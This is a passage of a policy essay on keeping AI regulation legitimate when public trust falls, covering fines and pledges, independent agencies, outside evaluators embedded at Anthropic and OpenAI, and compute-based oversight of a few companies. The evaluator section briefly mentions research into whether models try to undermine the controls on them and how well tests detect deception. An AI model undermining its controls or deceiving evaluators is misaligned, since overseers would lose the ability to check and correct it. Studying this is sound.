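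Parker also describes how outsiders can pressure companies in ways that officials can't. A regulator may not have enough staff to check the accounts of a restaurant chain that underpays its workers, but employees can expose the underpayment, and banks, investors and customers can then withdraw their support. Engineers, business customers and insurers could help an AI regulator in the same way.

### When trusting companies fails

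Feldman's work helps explain when regulators can rely on goodwill. Sanctions are safer if a violation could quickly harm other people. Goodwill matters more if regulators need people to do more than the minimum. If inspectors can measure compliance cheaply, they don't need to rely as much on people's motives.

For tests of dangerous AI models, these considerations conflict. Skipping a test could lead to serious harm, which is a reason to punish companies that do it. But a test is useful only if engineers try hard to find faults, and a company afraid of what a test might reveal could run it on time while avoiding the hardest questions. So a regulator might punish companies for skipping tests but treat them leniently when they find a problem and report it.

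A small fine can be worse than no fine. Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick (1999) asked people to imagine running factories that had agreed to reduce pollution. Participants cooperated less under a weak penalty than under none, apparently because they began to treat the decision as a matter of money instead of ethics. The experiment is a reason to doubt that a token fine is harmless, although the participants were playing a role and a frontier developer's lawyers may treat every rule as a financial matter anyway.

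Feldman and co-authors have had some success in reducing cheating with written pledges. In one experiment, people could earn rewards by reporting how many puzzles they had solved, knowing there was a 10 per cent chance of being checked. They claimed to have solved about twice as many as people who had to submit their answers. A written promise to be honest halved the gap, and its effect did not fade over ten puzzles. An AI regulator could ask managers to sign a similar pledge with each safety report at almost no cost, but the rewards for cheating would be much larger than in the experiment.

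In two experiments with about 1,200 Israelis, Feldman, Libby Maman and David Levi-Faur found that people trusted a fictional financial technology company more when the state monitored it closely. They trusted it less under every form of self-regulation than under state regulation, though the possibility of sanctions raised their trust. When monitoring was light, their trust in the company depended on how much they trusted the regulator. Light-touch AI rules may therefore work tolerably well while people have confidence in government, but lose public acceptance when job losses reduce that confidence.

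The evidence is mixed on whether punishment still works when trust is low. Daniel Balliet and Paul Van Lange combined 83 experiments from 18 societies and found that punishment increased cooperation more where people trusted one another. But in the 44-country tax experiment, strict enforcement helped slightly more under distrusted authorities. Most of the 83 experiments were games in which players punished each other, so the tax experiment is closer to a regulator's situation, although its taxpayers were imaginary.

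Feldman also warns about officials who profit from violations. Police can place a speed camera where a confusing change in the limit catches careful drivers, and then they have little reason to improve the signs. An AI regulator that kept the fines it collected would have less reason to clarify a vague rule. People might also suspect that its fines were meant to raise money, as some yellow vest protesters suspected of speed cameras.

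### Independence from politicians

An independent agency has leaders whom ministers can't easily dismiss or overrule. Many countries use such agencies to regulate banking, energy and data protection. If people are angry with politicians over lost jobs, an agency that visibly makes its own decisions might escape some of the blame. It might also withstand pressure from a government that wants to please the AI industry.

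The European Central Bank is one of the most independent public bodies in the world, but it lost a lot of public trust during the financial crisis. Michael Ehrmann, Michel Soudan and Livio Stracca (2013) traced this to the weak economy, the problems of the banks that people associated with it, and a general loss of trust in the European project. The central bank kept its powers because changing them would have required every EU country to agree.

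Independence therefore seems to protect an agency's powers better than it protects its popularity. Few AI regulators could be as well protected as the central bank, since most depend on a legislature that can amend an ordinary law or cut their budget. A fee on AI companies would give an agency a steadier income, but people might then think the industry was paying for favourable treatment.

Independent officials can also be slow to respond to public concern. California's elected attorney general opened an investigation of OpenAI within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face becoming public. An official who didn't depend on voters might have acted more cautiously.

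### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each let outside researchers work inside the company. The public could then, in principle, rely on people who work for neither the company nor a government. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help criminals or competitors.

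Six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk teams. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot block what they publish, but can require them to remove information in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

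OpenAI's terms are tighter. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

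*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's conditions, under which OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but cannot ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions.

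If an engineer told an evaluator about an accident the company had concealed, that condition would prevent the evaluator from publishing the story without separate proof. The engineer might then decide that speaking up wasn't worth the risk.

Researchers also complain that OpenAI has not given evaluators the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

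Keeping evaluators independent is also difficult. Anthropic argues that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess, and OpenAI has rules on conflicts of interest, but both companies chose their own evaluators. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role resembles contract work. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined.

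The best evidence on this problem comes from an experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013). Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported figures just below the legal limit when the real ones were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

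A government could copy this by choosing and paying the evaluators itself. Finding enough of them would be harder than in Gujarat, because few people can assess a frontier model and many of them have worked for AI companies or hope to. An AI evaluation is also harder to repeat than a measurement of chimney smoke.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank regulators' practice of placing examiners inside large banks. Those examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change, whereas METR can only publish and advise. Even official examiners can become too close to the people they supervise. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found that excessive deference to banks had weakened its supervision. Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce this risk, but each new team would need months to learn how a company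 works.

Nobody has measured whether outside evaluators increase public trust in AI companies or regulators. METR's November report on Anthropic corrected the company's own account, but readers had to trust METR on much of it because Anthropic had removed key evidence. A regulator who knows METR's work may accept that, but someone who has lost a job to AI and distrusts experts in general has less reason to.

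### Duties on a few companies

A government can also reduce its dependence on public trust by regulating fewer people. Five developers are much easier to supervise than five million users. If Rorie and colleagues are right about direct contact, officials can earn some goodwill by treating each developer fairly.

Companies that supply computing power are another small group that governments could regulate. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argue that computing power is easier to regulate than data or algorithms because large data centres are detectable, officials can count chips and deny people access to them, and very few companies make the most advanced chips. A government could require data centre operators to check who their largest customers are, report very large training runs and refuse service to a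 developer that has broken the rules.

A rough calculation shows why a training run that reaches SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations is hard to hide. A powerful chip might be capable of 10^15 operations a second, but in practice it would perform perhaps 40 per cent of that, or about 3.5 × 10^19 a day. One chip would therefore need nearly 2.9 million days, and a developer who wanted to finish in 100 days would need about 29,000 chips. Newer chips reduce that number, but the developer would still need a large data centre and a lot of electricity.

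Taxes provide good evidence that third-party reporting works. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven et al., 2011) analysed audits of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers and found almost no tax evasion on income that employers or banks reported to the authorities, but a lot on income that people reported themselves. Danes trust their government more than most people do, so trust alone evidently didn't keep them honest when nobody else reported what they earned.

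Tax reporting is an imperfect comparison for AI. An employer gains little by helping a worker evade tax, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon could lose money by reporting a customer. Google both trains models and rents out computing power, while Microsoft and Amazon have invested in developers that use their data centres. Developers could also split their training between countries or find methods that need less computing. None of these duties would recover an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

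Concentrating the duties on a few companies also doesn't remove the need for political support, because voters could elect politicians who would repeal the rules. And if a regulator made a mistake or was captured by the industry, that would affect the whole system of control.

People may also see this kind of control as illegitimate. A small group of officials and company experts would decide which models the public could use, often using secret evidence. Large developers could afford to comply more easily than new competitors, so the rules might protect the companies people already blame for lost jobs. Sastry, Heim and colleagues themselves warn that badly designed controls on computing could invade privacy and concentrate power.

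Most people would probably not object to AI regulation simply because the state was in charge. Lundgren and Tallberg found that, overall, people slightly preferred governments to technology companies for writing AI rules. But like the Australian workers who protested against tax evasion by the rich, people may accept close supervision of AI only if it visibly restrains the most powerful companies.

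A legislature could reduce the objection by setting the thresholds itself, publishing as much evidence as is safe and letting courts review decisions. These steps would apply Abiri's principles where they are most needed. They would also slow regulators down, and a company with good lawyers could use each review to delay an order. To limit the harm from such delays, an agency could require the company to stop a dangerous activity during the review, then compensate it if the order proved wrong.

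The table compares the options. None has direct evidence from AI layoffs.

| Option | Strain it addresses | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation and retraining | Anger at government over lost jobs | Voters turned less against the US president where more displaced workers got help | Often has a small effect, and someone else may get the credit |
| Citizens' assemblies and rights of appeal | A belief that the rules serve other people | In a Belgian experiment, an assembly raised support when the government followed its advice | Ignored advice lowers support, and people still dislike unwelcome outcomes |
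| Persuasion backed by penalties | Resentment among companies | US plants kept promises better under close inspection | The first violation may go unpunished, and officials may grow too friendly with companies |
| Independent agencies | Political pressure on regulators | The European Central Bank kept its powers after losing public trust | Independence does not prevent a loss of trust |
| Outside evaluators | Doubt about companies' own reports | Auditors in Gujarat were more honest when factories did not choose or pay them | AI companies choose the evaluators and can remove evidence |
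| Duties on a few developers and computing providers | Disobedience by large numbers of people | Danes rarely evaded tax on income that others reported | Control by a few experts and companies may itself look illegitimate |
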